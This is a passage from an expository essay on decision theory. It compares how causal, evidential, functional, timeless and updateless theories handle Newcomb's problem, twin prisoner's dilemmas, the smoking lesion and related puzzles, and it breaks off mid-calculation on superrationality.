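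Drescher then applies the hand example to Newcomb's problem. The state of the world at noon either leads, by physical law, to the agent's taking one box or it doesn't. The predictor examines the state to find out which, and fills the box accordingly. So the agent has a choice, in Drescher's sense, about what the noon state was like, and therefore about the million, without changing either. He thinks that anyone who says "the money is there or it isn't, so I may as well take both" is repeating the fatalist's mistake.

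That last step is less secure than the rest. The reply to the fatalist is convincing because the virtual agent's deliberation helps cause it to get the fruit, which it doesn't reliably reach without deliberating. Raising a hand does not help cause the state of the universe a billion years earlier. A causal decision theorist can accept the whole reply to the fatalist and still think that the same reasoning doesn't apply to the past. Drescher presents the argument as an appeal to intuition and admits that a fully convincing case would require a theory of the "would be if" relation, which the talk does not provide.

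*Decisions*, a LessWrong post on determinism, suggests why the example feels so odd. Before they reflect, people tend to assume that nothing settles their choices in advance and that the past is fixed independently of what they choose. These assumptions are compatible, but in a deterministic universe a choice has to agree with the past and the laws of nature, so rejecting the first assumption means revising the second too.

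### Leslie's mirror universe

Eighteen years before Drescher's talk, Leslie had tried to find a name for this kind of relation. In his story, a traveller crosses a plain and comes to what looks like a gigantic mirror. When he pushes against it, he feels flesh. The universe is symmetrical, and the flesh belongs to a double who has been making the same movements in the other half. Since the double has matched him perfectly, the universe must also be deterministic. If the traveller now throws a stone and kills a bird, another bird dies on the far side. The question is whether he has killed both.

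Leslie says that the traveller does not cause his double's throw, because the double's own hand throws the other stone. Each man acts from causes on his own side. If the traveller sees a snake creeping up on his double, he realises there must be one behind him too and runs from it, while the double runs out of his own fear. Yet if the traveller threw a stone, the double would throw one too. Leslie calls this relation *quasi-causing*.

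Quasi-causing is meant to be stronger than evidence. When the traveller throws, he makes certain that his double throws, rather than just becoming confident of it, because the double could not fail to throw. Leslie considers this "just as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done". Unlike causation, quasi-causing is reciprocal, since the double quasi-causes the traveller's throw in the same way.

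Leslie applies the idea to a choice that seems to affect the past. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as he could at the last moment. Each time, he has found a note in the opaque box, signed "Professor Laplace", that correctly names his choice. Leslie says there would be no paradox if taking both boxes really caused the earlier prediction, but he thinks backwards causation would be so strange that it is best to abandon that explanation.

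Leslie supposes that the professor has a computer model of the agent which develops faster than the agent. If the agent takes the visible thousand, he quasi-causes the model to have taken a simulated thousand earlier. The professor saw the model do this and so left the opaque box empty, which is ordinary forward causation. The computer's previous states also caused the model's choice in the ordinary way. Leslie sees no conflict, since one thing can cause an event while any number of replicas quasi-cause it.

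He holds that quasi-causing can link pieces of behaviour that have similar causes, but never links behaviour to those causes. Suppose identical twins share a gene that tends to produce both a certain habit and a serious disease. A twin who takes up the habit may quasi-cause his brother to take it up, but he doesn't quasi-cause his brother to have the disease, or either of them to have the gene.

Leslie's limit gives the answer that most people want in the smoking lesion problem, but it is hard to see what justifies it. Leslie says that the traveller ensures his double's throw because the double would throw if he did. In a deterministic universe, one can argue equally well that the earlier state of the world would have been different if the traveller had not thrown. Drescher accepts that consequence, and his hand-raising example is essentially a case of it. Under Leslie's limit, though, the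 example would count as an illusion, because a state with P is among the causes of the raised hand. Leslie and Drescher therefore disagree about whether an agent can ensure anything about the causes of her own act, even though both favour one-boxing and deny that it involves backwards causation.

### Writing on a distant whiteboard

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used bold language to argue that an agent can "control" events she has no causal interaction with, including events in the past. He called this a wild and disorienting fact.

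His main case is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a deterministic computer program, each an agent that wants money only for itself. The copies run in identical simulated rooms, each with a whiteboard and some markers. The rooms are so far apart that even a light signal sent when one copy chooses would arrive too late to affect the other's choice. Each copy can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself.

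Suppose a copy wants certain words to appear on the other's whiteboard. All it has to do is write them on its own. If someone offered it ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, it would fail, however wild its impulses or devious its plans. Tossing a coin from its simulated pocket wouldn't help, because the other coin would land the same way. (It could succeed if it got hold of randomness from outside the simulation, but then the inputs would no longer be identical.)

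Carlsmith concludes that only two results are possible, a million each or a thousand each, and that taking the thousand would be crazy. He also objects to the causal agent's arithmetic. If she is 99% sure that her copy will take the thousand, she values sending the million at 1% of a million, or $10,000. But she knows that she will receive a million if she sends it, so she has no reason to expect $10,000.

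To bring in the past, Carlsmith supposes that the agent is copied on Monday and chooses on Friday. After choosing, she could run an untouched copy stored on Monday on the same inputs and watch it make the same choice. Her choice on Friday therefore settles what her state on Monday was always going to lead to. Carlsmith distinguishes this from changing the past in the way one might replace the milk in a fridge with juice, because her state on Monday was the same all along.

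Carlsmith connects this with an old argument against free will. According to this argument, if the past and the laws of nature allow only one act, then being free to act otherwise would mean being free to choose the past or the laws. Nobody can choose either, so nobody is free. Carlsmith is a *compatibilist*, meaning he thinks free choice can exist in a deterministic world. He therefore reverses the argument and concludes that because people are free to choose, they are, in some sense, free to choose the past.

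In another argument, he has the reader imagine rehearsing Newcomb's problem with play money, an idea he takes from Drescher's book. The agent plays many times and tries to fool the predictor, by reaching for one box and then grabbing both, or by using more and more complicated reasoning. The predictor is right every time. Before long she would feel that she could decide what the opaque box contained. By the time she played for real money, she would know what each choice led to.

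The feeling of control would be strong, but Carlsmith acknowledges that it can weaken. A causal decision theorist can object that in every rehearsal where she took one box, she would have had $1,000 more by taking both. The feeling also fades as the copies become less alike, because they soon start playing around in different ways. With perfect copies, each controls the other, so Carlsmith thinks neither is the other's puppet.

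### Is it control?

A causal decision theorist can agree that the whiteboards will match, that the professor's model ran first, and that anyone who sees Drescher raise his hand may infer what the universe was like a billion years ago. But he denies that any of this is the kind of control that should guide action.

When a puppeteer's hand jerks, the puppet moves, whether she meant to move it or somebody bumped into her. With Carlsmith's copies, if a technician moved one's arm, the other's would stay where it was. A one-boxer will reply that choosing is different from having one's arm moved, because the deliberation that leads to the act goes on in both rooms. That is a good reply, and no further measurement of the rooms would settle the disagreement.

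The dispute over how to read the word "if" comes up again here. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* borrows an example from Frank Jackson. Fred stands on the edge of a roof and then steps back. One onlooker says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another replies that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only with a net below him, so he would have lived. Both remarks make sense. The first speaker keeps the past as it was, while the second works backwards from the jump to what must have led to it. Lewis called the second sort of conditional "backtracking" and argued that only the first, standard sort describes an act's effects.

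Drescher's claim about his hand backtracks. On the standard reading, if he had kept his hand down, the universe of a billion years ago would have been just as it was. But under the actual laws, a universe in that state leads to a raised hand. Lewis accepted that the laws would therefore have been broken. He held that the nearest possibility in which a person acts differently has the same past until shortly before the act, and then a small "miracle", a local violation of the actual laws. The miracle is part of his account of what makes such a conditional true, and he didn't think that anyone can perform one. On this reading, the opaque box would have had the same contents whatever the agent had chosen, which is why a causal decision theorist takes both boxes.

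Determinism is a problem for this position. *Decision-making under determinism* explains that an agent has no causal control over the distant past or the laws, but if the laws are deterministic, they and the past together logically settle what she will do. So she can't hold both fixed while she imagines acting in different ways. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has used this problem to construct bets on which CDT appears to give bad advice.

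Letting the laws vary causes a problem for CDT when the bet is about the laws. McNamara discusses a case of Ahmed's in which an agent is almost certain that L states the true deterministic laws. She must choose between a bet that pays $1 if L is true and one that pays $1 if L is false. She should obviously bet on L. Suppose she does, and L is true. On Lewis's reading, if she had bet against L, a miracle would have occurred, L would have been false, and she would still have won $1. So CDT permits her to bet against something she is almost certain is true. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga builds a similar case in which the agent endorses or denies a set of laws by raising her hand or leaving it down.

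Holding the past fixed causes trouble when the bet is about the past. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) describes another of Ahmed's cases, which resembles Drescher's example with money added. An agent must take one of two bets on a proposition about the past and the laws. She knows that the proposition is true exactly when the past and the laws determine that she takes Bet 2.

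| | Proposition true | Proposition false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $2 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 is better by $8 if the proposition is true and by $9 if it is false. The agent cannot cause it to be true or false, so CDT recommends Bet 1 for the same reason that it recommends two-boxing. But if she takes Bet 1, the proposition is false and she loses $1, whereas if she takes Bet 2, it is true and she wins $2. She could get the other two outcomes in the table, winning $10 or losing $10, only if the laws were violated.

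Most people think she should take Bet 2, and this is the best evidence for something like Drescher's view. She seems to have a good reason to act for the sake of a fact about the past that her act doesn't cause. Some causal decision theorists, whom Sandgren and Williamson call "die-hard causalists", are not moved by such cases. Suppose Simone is 99% confident of some proposition about the past and may bet on it. If she bets, she wins a car worth $10,000 if the proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false. She also knows that if it is true, the laws determine that she won't bet. Given the laws, then, she can only lose $10 by betting. The die-hards still tell her to bet, because the causal calculation values the bet at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10, or $9,899.90.

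Sandgren and Williamson prefer to repair the theory. Their agent ignores any combination of act and circumstances that she knows would break the laws of nature, then makes the usual causal calculation with the rest. Simone refuses the bet. In the table above, only the loss of $1 and the gain of $2 remain, so the agent takes Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem, a wrong prediction from a 99% accurate predictor breaks no law that the agent knows of, so all four outcomes stay in the calculation and she takes both boxes.

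McNamara repairs the conditionals by paying closer attention to how their meaning shifts with context. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, challenges the dilemma itself. On his account of such conditionals, an agent can say that, had she chosen differently, the laws would not have been violated and the universe would not have begun differently. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, answers Elga by treating the laws as a kind of predictor.

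So a person can reject Ahmed's losing bets, accept determinism and still take both boxes. But Sandgren and Williamson's rule has an awkward consequence when applied to a flawless version of Drescher's predictor. If an agent were certain that a wrong prediction would break the laws of nature, it seems she would have to exclude both outcomes in which the prediction is wrong. She would then compare $1,000,000 with $1,000 and take one box, but she would take both if the predictor were right 99.9% of the time.

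Leslie knew of people who held a view like this in 1991, and he thought the jump unreasonable. He asked them to imagine an actor who tries to copy their movements and occasionally slips. Their movements cause the actor's, and nobody would ignore that influence because of a small chance that the actor might fail. The causal decision theorist can answer that the actor is watching the person he imitates and is really affected by them, whereas the predictor has already finished her work.

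## How do the theories called acausal use causation?

The theories called acausal use causation to very different degrees. An evidential agent can leave out causal structure and work with probabilities alone. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) needs a causal graph, just as a causal agent does, but with some extra nodes and arrows. Updateless decision theory (UDT), as Wei Dai first proposed it, has no graph and no explicit notion of cause. Its agents reason about computer programs instead.

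### Three formulas for one problem

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes EDT, CDT and FDT in a common notation. In each theory, the agent calculates a number for each option and picks the option with the highest number.

- EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs]
- FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

E is expected value, U is utility, and the vertical bar means "given". D is the agent's decision, and d is one of the acts she could choose. Obs is what she has observed beforehand, and "do" marks an intervention, as in the barometer example.

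D̃ is the agent's *decision rule*, meaning her whole policy, and d̃ is one such rule. The FDT formula has no Obs because an FDT agent does not revise her estimates of the options based on what she observes. This feature, called updatelessness, makes no difference in the standard Newcomb's problem, where she observes no evidence about what is in the opaque box.

In the graph for Newcomb's problem, the decision rule replaces the agent's predisposition as the common cause of her act and the prediction.

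Yudkowsky and Soares follow three agents through the problem: Eve, who uses EDT, Carl, who uses CDT, and Fiona, who uses FDT.

Eve makes the same evidential calculation as before, expecting $990,000 from one box and $11,000 from both. She infers her decision rule from her act, and the prediction from that rule. The method fails if she is already certain of her choice. If she gives two-boxing a probability of zero, the probability of a full box given two-boxing is undefined, and she takes one box because it is the only option she can evaluate.

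Carl sets D = one box by intervention. This removes the arrow from rule to act, so the chance of a full box is the same for both options, and taking two boxes still has an expected payoff $1,000 higher.

Fiona sets D̃ = one box, then follows the arrows forwards to both her act and the prediction. In this hypothetical she takes one box and the predictor has probably foreseen it, so her expected payoff is $990,000. If she sets D̃ = both boxes, it is $11,000.

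Fiona's numbers are the same as Eve's, but Eve had to reason backwards along an arrow, from her act to its source. Fiona reasons only forwards, using the same kind of calculation as Carl but on a different node.

By the end of her deliberation, Fiona is almost certain that she will take one box, and so about 99% certain that the box is full. She still doesn't switch to taking both, because to evaluate that option she has to imagine her decision function giving a different answer, and in that hypothetical the predictor has probably left the box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares say she doesn't believe her act sends any signal back to the earlier prediction. They compare her hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which she uses to rank her options and then throws away.

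The three formulas also require different information. If many people like Eve have already played, she only needs to look up what the one-boxers and two-boxers won to fill in her formula. Those records don't help Carl, who wants to know what happens when somebody sets the act from outside. MacDermott and colleagues describe a suitable experiment, in which an experimenter randomly assigns acts to similar people and records their winnings. The predictor must have no way of foreseeing the assignments. Over enough players, the box would be full equally often in both groups, and those assigned two boxes would be $1,000 richer on average. It is less obvious which experiment would provide the information Fiona needs.

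### Physical and logical causation

The problem arises in the twin prisoner's dilemma. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the agent can see that her opponent shares her source code. She knows that the code will compile into the same policy on both machines, but she can find out what that policy does only by deciding.

She is supposed to intervene on her policy, which can be understood in two ways. One is to imagine somebody tampering with the compiled program on her machine, which changes her choice but not her twin's. In the graph for this case, the shared source code is a common cause of the two policies, and no arrow runs from one policy to the other. This is physical causation, the kind Pearl's theory is about.

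The other way is to imagine that this source code compiled differently wherever it occurs. Then the twin's policy changes along with hers, and the graph has an arrow from one policy to the other. MacDermott and colleagues call this a logical-causal model. Fiona uses it, so when she sets her rule to "cooperate", her twin cooperates too.

Newcomb's problem doesn't separate the two notions. A causal agent who chose among decision rules instead of acts would take one box even with an ordinary physical graph, because his rule already existed when the predictor studied it. (Carl can object that by the time he faces the boxes, it is too late to affect what she studied.) The same agent would still defect against a twin, because intervening on his own rule doesn't change the twin's. The intervention would favor cooperation only if the graph included the logical arrow.

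Eve cooperates on either graph. Her cooperation is evidence that her twin is cooperating whichever way the arrows point, so she doesn't need to distinguish between the graphs to decide.

An experimenter could reprogram both machines, but she would first have to decide which machines count as running the same code, and that is part of what Fiona wanted to learn. This is easy with two identical programs but much harder with two people who merely think alike. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT has "an epistemic problem" because nobody could yet say, even in principle, how its followers would discover the facts they need. They thought this would require a formal theory of logical causality.

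### Subjunctive dependence

Fiona tracks a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*, in which the behaviour of two systems depends on a function that both compute, as with the matching calculators. In Newcomb's problem, this function takes Fiona's beliefs and goals and returns an act. Her brain computes it, and the predictor's model of her also computes it, more or less accurately.

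Under this definition, Fiona's act and the prediction both depend on what the function returns, but the prediction doesn't depend on her act. Philosophers distinguish a type from its tokens. The word "the" is one type, and each printed "the" on a page is a token of it. Carl intervenes on a token, his own act on this occasion, while Fiona intervenes on the type, which changes all its tokens together.

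Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. They imagine a scribe in Paris who watches a calculator and writes down whatever it displays. The display causes what she writes, by way of light, her eyes and her hand. What she writes also depends subjunctively on the calculator's output, because if the output had been different, she would have written something different.

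The example doesn't fit the definition very well. The scribe isn't adding anything up, and she would copy a wrong answer as faithfully as a right one, so it is odd to say she computes the same function as the calculator. The claim makes more sense if subjunctive dependence covers everything that would be different if the function's output were different, including the other systems that compute the function and whatever those systems cause.

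Read this way, the claim explains how FDT and CDT are related. If Fiona is deciding whether to turn on a lamp, her decision function's output determines whether she presses the switch, and pressing the switch causes the lamp to light. So she takes the light into account, just as Carl does. An FDT agent considers every effect of her act, and also anything that matches her act for reasons other than being caused by it. The two theories differ only when there is something of this second kind, for instance when somebody is predicting her.

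FDT leaves out accidental correlations, such as the matching color of the two pink calculators. It also leaves out correlations that have a physical explanation but don't pass through the decision function, as in the smoking lesion problem discussed below.

### A node for a sum

The extra node comes from timeless decision theory (TDT), a predecessor of FDT that Yudkowsky set out in 2010 as an addition to ordinary causal graphs.

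Suppose someone has inspected two calculators, each about to work out 6288 + 1048. She knows every relevant physical fact about them, but she hasn't done the sum, and she gives 7336 and 7326 a 50% chance each because she is unsure about a carry. In an ordinary causal graph, the two displays are independent once their common causes are known, so the chance that they agree is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. But she should be almost certain that they will agree.

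Her remaining uncertainty is about arithmetic, and the graph has no node to represent it. Adding a node for the result of the sum, with an arrow to each display, fixes this. At that node she gives 7336 and 7326 a probability of one half each, and the displays agree in either case. Yudkowsky's timeless decision diagrams have nodes of this kind, for abstract computations whose results the agent doesn't know.

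TDT then treats the agent's own decision as such a computation. While she is deliberating, she doesn't know what she will conclude, just as she doesn't know the sum. So the graph gets a node for her conclusion, with arrows to her act and to anything else that computes the same thing, such as a twin or a good simulation. To evaluate an option, she sets that node directly and recalculates what lies downstream. This is why *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes TDT as "a causality-based decision theory". FDT kept the same basic procedure seven years later.

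The arrows from the new node follow the same rules in the calculation as causal arrows, although they do not represent physical causes. Yudkowsky argues that diagrams with such nodes represent physical reality better than diagrams without them. He also notes that one can use these diagrams to analyse a problem without adopting TDT. A causal decision theorist could draw the computation node and agree that it explains why the twins' choices match, but still intervene on his act rather than on that node.

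### Programs instead of arrows

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009), the agent is a computer program with source code S. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. It compares two possible outputs, Y and Z, by working out what would follow if S returned Y rather than Z on input X.

The first consequences of S returning Y on input X are mathematical. Any program that calls S, or a logically equivalent subroutine, with input X gets Y back. These consequences extend to the physical world because one can treat a universe as a very large program that contains S. An agent who doesn't know which universe she is in gives weight to several such programs. She estimates how they would run for each output she might return, then returns the output with the best results on average.

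Newcomb's problem is then a short program that predicts S's answer, puts the million in the box if the prediction is "one box", calls S itself, and counts the money. S can read this program and infer that if it returns "one box", the prediction was probably "one box" and the total is probably $1,000,000. This inference includes no claim about which event causes which, or even which comes first.

UDT does not deny causation either, because it still counts ordinary effects. If the program describes a room where pressing a switch lights a lamp, then the lit lamp is among the consequences of returning "press". The causes that physicists and electricians describe are part of how the program runs, and the agent doesn't need to identify them.

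UDT's choices depend heavily on how the agent estimates what follows from each output. Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies sensible beliefs about mathematical facts the agent hasn't worked out, and he says that it stands in for the solution to an open problem. UDT needs these beliefs to be right, just as TDT needs somebody to draw the right graph. Neither theory explains how to get the beliefs or the graph.

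The 2009 version chooses an output for the input actually received. That can go wrong when copies receive different inputs. Suppose one copy sees the label "1" and the other sees "2". Each says "left" or "right", and both win a prize if their answers differ. Neither copy has a reason to prefer either answer until she knows what the other will say. But if each works out the best rule for answering both labels, with a fixed way of breaking ties, they can both arrive at "left for 1, right for 2" and win every time.

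A revision in early 2010 made this change, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for the later version. The agent considers every possible rule f from inputs to outputs and calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over the ways E in which the programs might unfold, U(E) is how much the agent values each of them, and M(f, E) is the probability she gives it on the assumption that she follows f. She finds the best rule, looks up her input in it, and does what it says. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the theory in the same way, as choosing the best mapping from observations to actions.

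People disagree about how to classify UDT. MacDermott and colleagues say that Dai intended it as an evidential theory, but they prefer to group it with FDT because both seem meant to capture the same kind of dependence. They admit that the two are hard to compare because neither has a full formal definition.

### A causal agent who can draw extra arrows

Stuart Armstrong's *ACDT*, short for "(a)causal decision theory", changes CDT as little as possible. The agent first removes the arrows pointing into its decision, as any causal agent does. It then considers graphs with new arrows from the decision to other nodes, including nodes for earlier events. It tries to learn from experience which graph predicts best, and uses that graph to choose in the usual causal way.

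Suppose such an agent plays Newcomb's problem ten times as an experiment, taking one box in five rounds and both in the other five. The opaque box is full in exactly the rounds when it one-boxed. Without an arrow from decision to prediction, the agent can do no better than give the box a 50% chance of being full each time, so the probability of this record is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. With the arrow and a 99% accurate predictor, it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The record favours the arrow by more than 900 to 1. Even an agent that started with odds of 100 to 1 against the arrow would now believe in it and take one box from then on.

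The agent doesn't need a view on what the arrow stands for. It could be a signal going back in time, or a predictor with a good model of the agent. Armstrong presents this as a virtue because it focuses attention on finding the right graph. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent notices that it and its opponent always do the same thing, and cooperates without ever thinking that they are identical.

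One commenter on the post thought it would be easier to believe that an acausal decision theory is correct than that the causal structure is different. That seems a fair reaction if one reads the arrows as causal. But the arrows show what correlates with the choices the agent makes when nobody interferes. They aren't causal in Pearl's sense, because if an outsider grabbed the agent's hand at the last moment, the agent's act would change but the prediction would not.

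The agent also has to learn slowly, from repeated trials or from watching others it has learned to regard as similar. In acausal trade it would never see its partner or find out whether the trade had worked, so it would have no data to test the arrow. Armstrong thinks it might learn to trade this way by generalising from easier cases, and says some people may see the difficulty as an advantage.

### The smoking lesion

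FDT agrees with EDT on Newcomb's problem and the twins case, but the two disagree on the smoking lesion problem. That problem is the standard case for showing that FDT is not just a more elaborate version of EDT.

In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause the cancer. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

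These figures don't yet settle what EDT recommends, because they don't say how closely smoking goes with the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares reuse Eve's probabilities from Newcomb's problem with new labels, which amounts to assuming that everyone who smokes has the lesion and everyone who refrains lacks it. Then:

- Refrain: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Smoke: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

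Eve refrains, because smoking would be terrible news. Carl reasons that smoking won't change whether he has the lesion. Whatever his chance of surviving, he is $1,000 better off if he smokes.

Fiona's calculation takes a little more setting up. The lesion affects people by changing what they like, so there are two versions of her decision function, one for a person who enjoys smoking and one for a person who mildly dislikes it. Fiona doesn't know which version controls her act. Let p be the probability that she has the lesion, and let q be the probability that the version without the lesion would choose to smoke. She considers what to have the smoking-lover's version return:

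- Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)
- Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The $10,000 is the value of a 1% chance of surviving with the lesion, and the $990,000 is the value of a 99% chance of surviving without it. The second halves of the two lines are identical because, if she lacks the lesion, this version of the function doesn't determine what she does. Smoking is worth p × $1,000 more than refraining. If p is 50% and q is zero, smoking is worth $500,500 and refraining $500,000.

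Both lines use the same p because changing the output of her decision function changes what she does, but not whether she has a lesion or how the lesion behaves. Her graph for Newcomb's problem connects the function to the prediction, but her graph for this problem has no such connection to the cancer, because no part of the disease computes what she will decide.

In 1969 Nozick asked one-boxers what difference between predictor cases and lesion cases could justify treating them differently. Gibbard and Harper thought there was none. The two kinds of case can have exactly the same probabilities and the same causal graph in CDT. FDT treats them differently because a predictor models the agent's reasoning and a lesion doesn't.

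Yudkowsky had made the same point for TDT with a case about chewing gum rather than smoking, partly because everybody knows that smoking does cause cancer. In his story, gum protects against deadly throat abscesses. Among people with a certain gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of them. Among people without the gene, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers do. But people with the gene are much more likely to chew gum, so chewers as a group die far more often. An agent who avoided gum because of the overall figures would raise her own risk, whether or not she had the gene.

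### The tickle defence

Evidential decision theorists have a good reply, which comes from Eells. He argued that a choice is no longer evidence once an agent knows her own desires. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, and someone deciding whether to smoke can usually feel that craving, the "tickle", beforehand. If the chance of a lesion given her craving is 80%, it stays 80% whether or not she smokes. The evidential calculation then favours smoking by $1,000, as Carl's does.

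Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the problem is contrived, because it needs an agent who is ignorant of her own desires. They add that Eve's probabilities mislead her. If everyone around her used EDT as she does, nobody would smoke, and smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The correlation must come from people who decide differently, and Eve must not realise this. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers give it up.

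In their preferred case against EDT, knowing one's own mind doesn't help. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is always right and known to be honest finds out whether the rumour is true. He will send her a letter asking for $1,000 in only two cases: she has no termites and will pay on receiving it, or she has termites and will not pay. She receives the letter, in which he explains all this, and must decide whether to pay.

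Given that she has the letter, paying means she has no termites and refusing means she does. An evidential agent therefore compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays, even if she knows her own desires perfectly. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. A woman who would pay gets the letter whenever her house is sound, so she loses $1,000 in 99% of cases and $1,000,000 in the other 1%, an average of $10,990. A woman who would refuse loses only the $1,000,000 in 1% of cases, an average of $10,000.

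Carl refuses because whether there were termites was settled before he chose. Fiona refuses too, because her graph has an arrow from her decision function to the letter's arrival, since the predictor consulted a model of that function, but no arrow from it to the termites. Armstrong's agent might at first consider an arrow from its decision to the termites. After enough letters, it would find that the arrow didn't improve its predictions and would drop it.

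The example shows that an evidential agent can go wrong by evaluating the act after reading the letter. She may not need Fiona's logical arrows to fix this. The averages above compare two policies without using causation, and an evidentialist who chose her policy in advance would refuse. MacDermott and colleagues think an evidential theory that selects decision rules in this way is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It would need only ordinary probabilities, and they think it disagrees with FDT only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

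### What if a function returned something else?

The main technical objection to FDT is that it requires the agent to reason about impossible hypotheticals. Topper (2020) states it simply in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*. Call the agent's decision function f and her situation x, and suppose the best act is b, so that f(x) = b. To discover that b is best, she has to compare it with some other act c by asking what would happen if f(x) were c. But a function has only one value for a given input, so f(x) = c is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 = 3159.

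A conditional with an impossible "if" clause is a *counterpossible*. The usual theories of conditionals handle these badly. On Lewis's account, a conditional is true if its second half holds in the nearest possible situations where its first half does. When there are no such situations, the conditional is automatically true. So "if Fiona's function had returned 'both boxes', the box would have been empty" and "if Fiona's function had returned 'both boxes', the box would have been full" both count as true, and she can't use them to choose.

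Drawing logical conclusions from the supposition doesn't work either. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* discusses an agent who always picks the most valuable act, and who knows that act A6 is worth 6 and another act is worth 7. If she supposes that she picks A6, it follows that A6 is worth at least 7, because she always picks the best act. The inference is valid, but its conclusion contradicts what she knows. An intervention avoids this by deleting the link through which the values of the acts determine her choice, so she can suppose that she picks A6 and leave its value at 6.

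FDT needs interventions on a graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares require that somebody supply the graph in advance. They would have liked a general method for revising one's probabilities on the supposition that some mathematical statement is true, even if it is false, but they say it isn't clear how to define one. They also consider having the agent imagine that she has a different decision function, instead of imagining a different output from her actual one. This doesn't avoid the problem, because the predictor studied her actual function. She would have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like the new one, which raises the same difficulty.

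Some proponents of FDT call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles, which are conditionals with impossible antecedents, its main drawback relative to CDT, but they regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent doesn't need a theory of all counterpossibles, only answers to questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's function gave a different output. People seem to answer such questions fairly well in practice when they notice that someone is predicting them.

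The comparison with mathematicians supports them only up to a point. Nobody knows yet whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so a mathematician who supposes it false is exploring something that may turn out to be the case. Fiona's position is similar early in her deliberation, before she knows what her function returns. It is different once she has worked out that she one-boxes, because she still has to say what would have happened if she hadn't. Her confidence that the box would have been empty seems reasonable, but it comes from the graph, and the graph was drawn by someone who already thought that predictions should vary with the function and lesions should not. (This is separate from the complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher's critique, that FDT recommends the wrong acts.)

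Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that if the world is deterministic, Carl can perform only one act, so he too compares options that can't happen. They conclude that CDT and FDT have analogous difficulties, which are therefore no reason to prefer one theory to the other.

The analogy holds only in part. When Carl imagines acting differently, he imagines a small violation of the laws of nature, as in Lewis's account. Such a world is physically impossible, but one can describe it without contradiction and say what would happen in it. Fiona has to imagine a violation of mathematics, so she has no consistent world to describe.

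## When does another agent's choice depend on yours?

A woman who cooperates with her twin because they think alike doesn't have to believe that she is making him cooperate, though it can sound as if she does. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, explains why with a long-division problem. Someone has a pile of sealed envelopes on her desk, each holding another person's answer to 507 ÷ 13. She writes down 49, checks her working, and changes it to 39. Because she trusts that other people can divide too, she now thinks the envelopes contain 39s instead of 49s. Her correction changes what she believes about their answers without changing the answers themselves.

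Hofstadter thought the choice between cooperating and defecting could work in the same way. If reasoning alone settles the choice, whatever leads one careful player to cooperate also leads the others to cooperate, including any who have already sealed their answers. He admitted that "I'll choose C and then everyone will" sounds like voodoo, and he blamed the word "choose", since schoolchildren don't choose what 507 divided by 13 is. In *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a LessWrong discussion of his essays, one reader wrote in response to this passage that "the whole acausal thing" now felt much less mysterious.

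The comparison with arithmetic slightly overstates the case for cooperation. Everyone agrees on how to check a long division, but philosophers still disagree about whether cooperating is the right answer. How closely another player's reasoning matches the agent's depends on who that player is.

### Copies, modellers and like-minded strangers

An exact copy is the easiest partner to reason about. The agent doesn't need to know the copy's policy, only that it is the same as hers and that the copy has the same information. She finds out what the copy will do by making up her own mind. If somebody tells only the copy that the money is fake, the two may choose differently.

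A player who models the agent can be quite unlike her, as Newcomb's predictor is, but he needs a good forecast of her choice. She needs to know that he has one and how he acts on it. She has an excellent reason to cooperate if he cooperates exactly when he expects her to, but his forecast gives her no reason to if he defects whatever he expects, even if the forecast is perfect.

Two strangers may also reach the same conclusion from similar reasons, with no copying or detailed modelling. For this, Hofstadter requires the players to be "superrational", meaning that each is rational, relies on the others being rational, relies on their relying on it, and so on without end. Two people who seem very alike can fail this condition if one of them has never thought about the symmetry of their situation.

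### How much dependence is enough?

Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice she makes. With the payoffs used earlier for the twin prisoner's dilemma, an evidential agent calculates:

- Cooperate: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p
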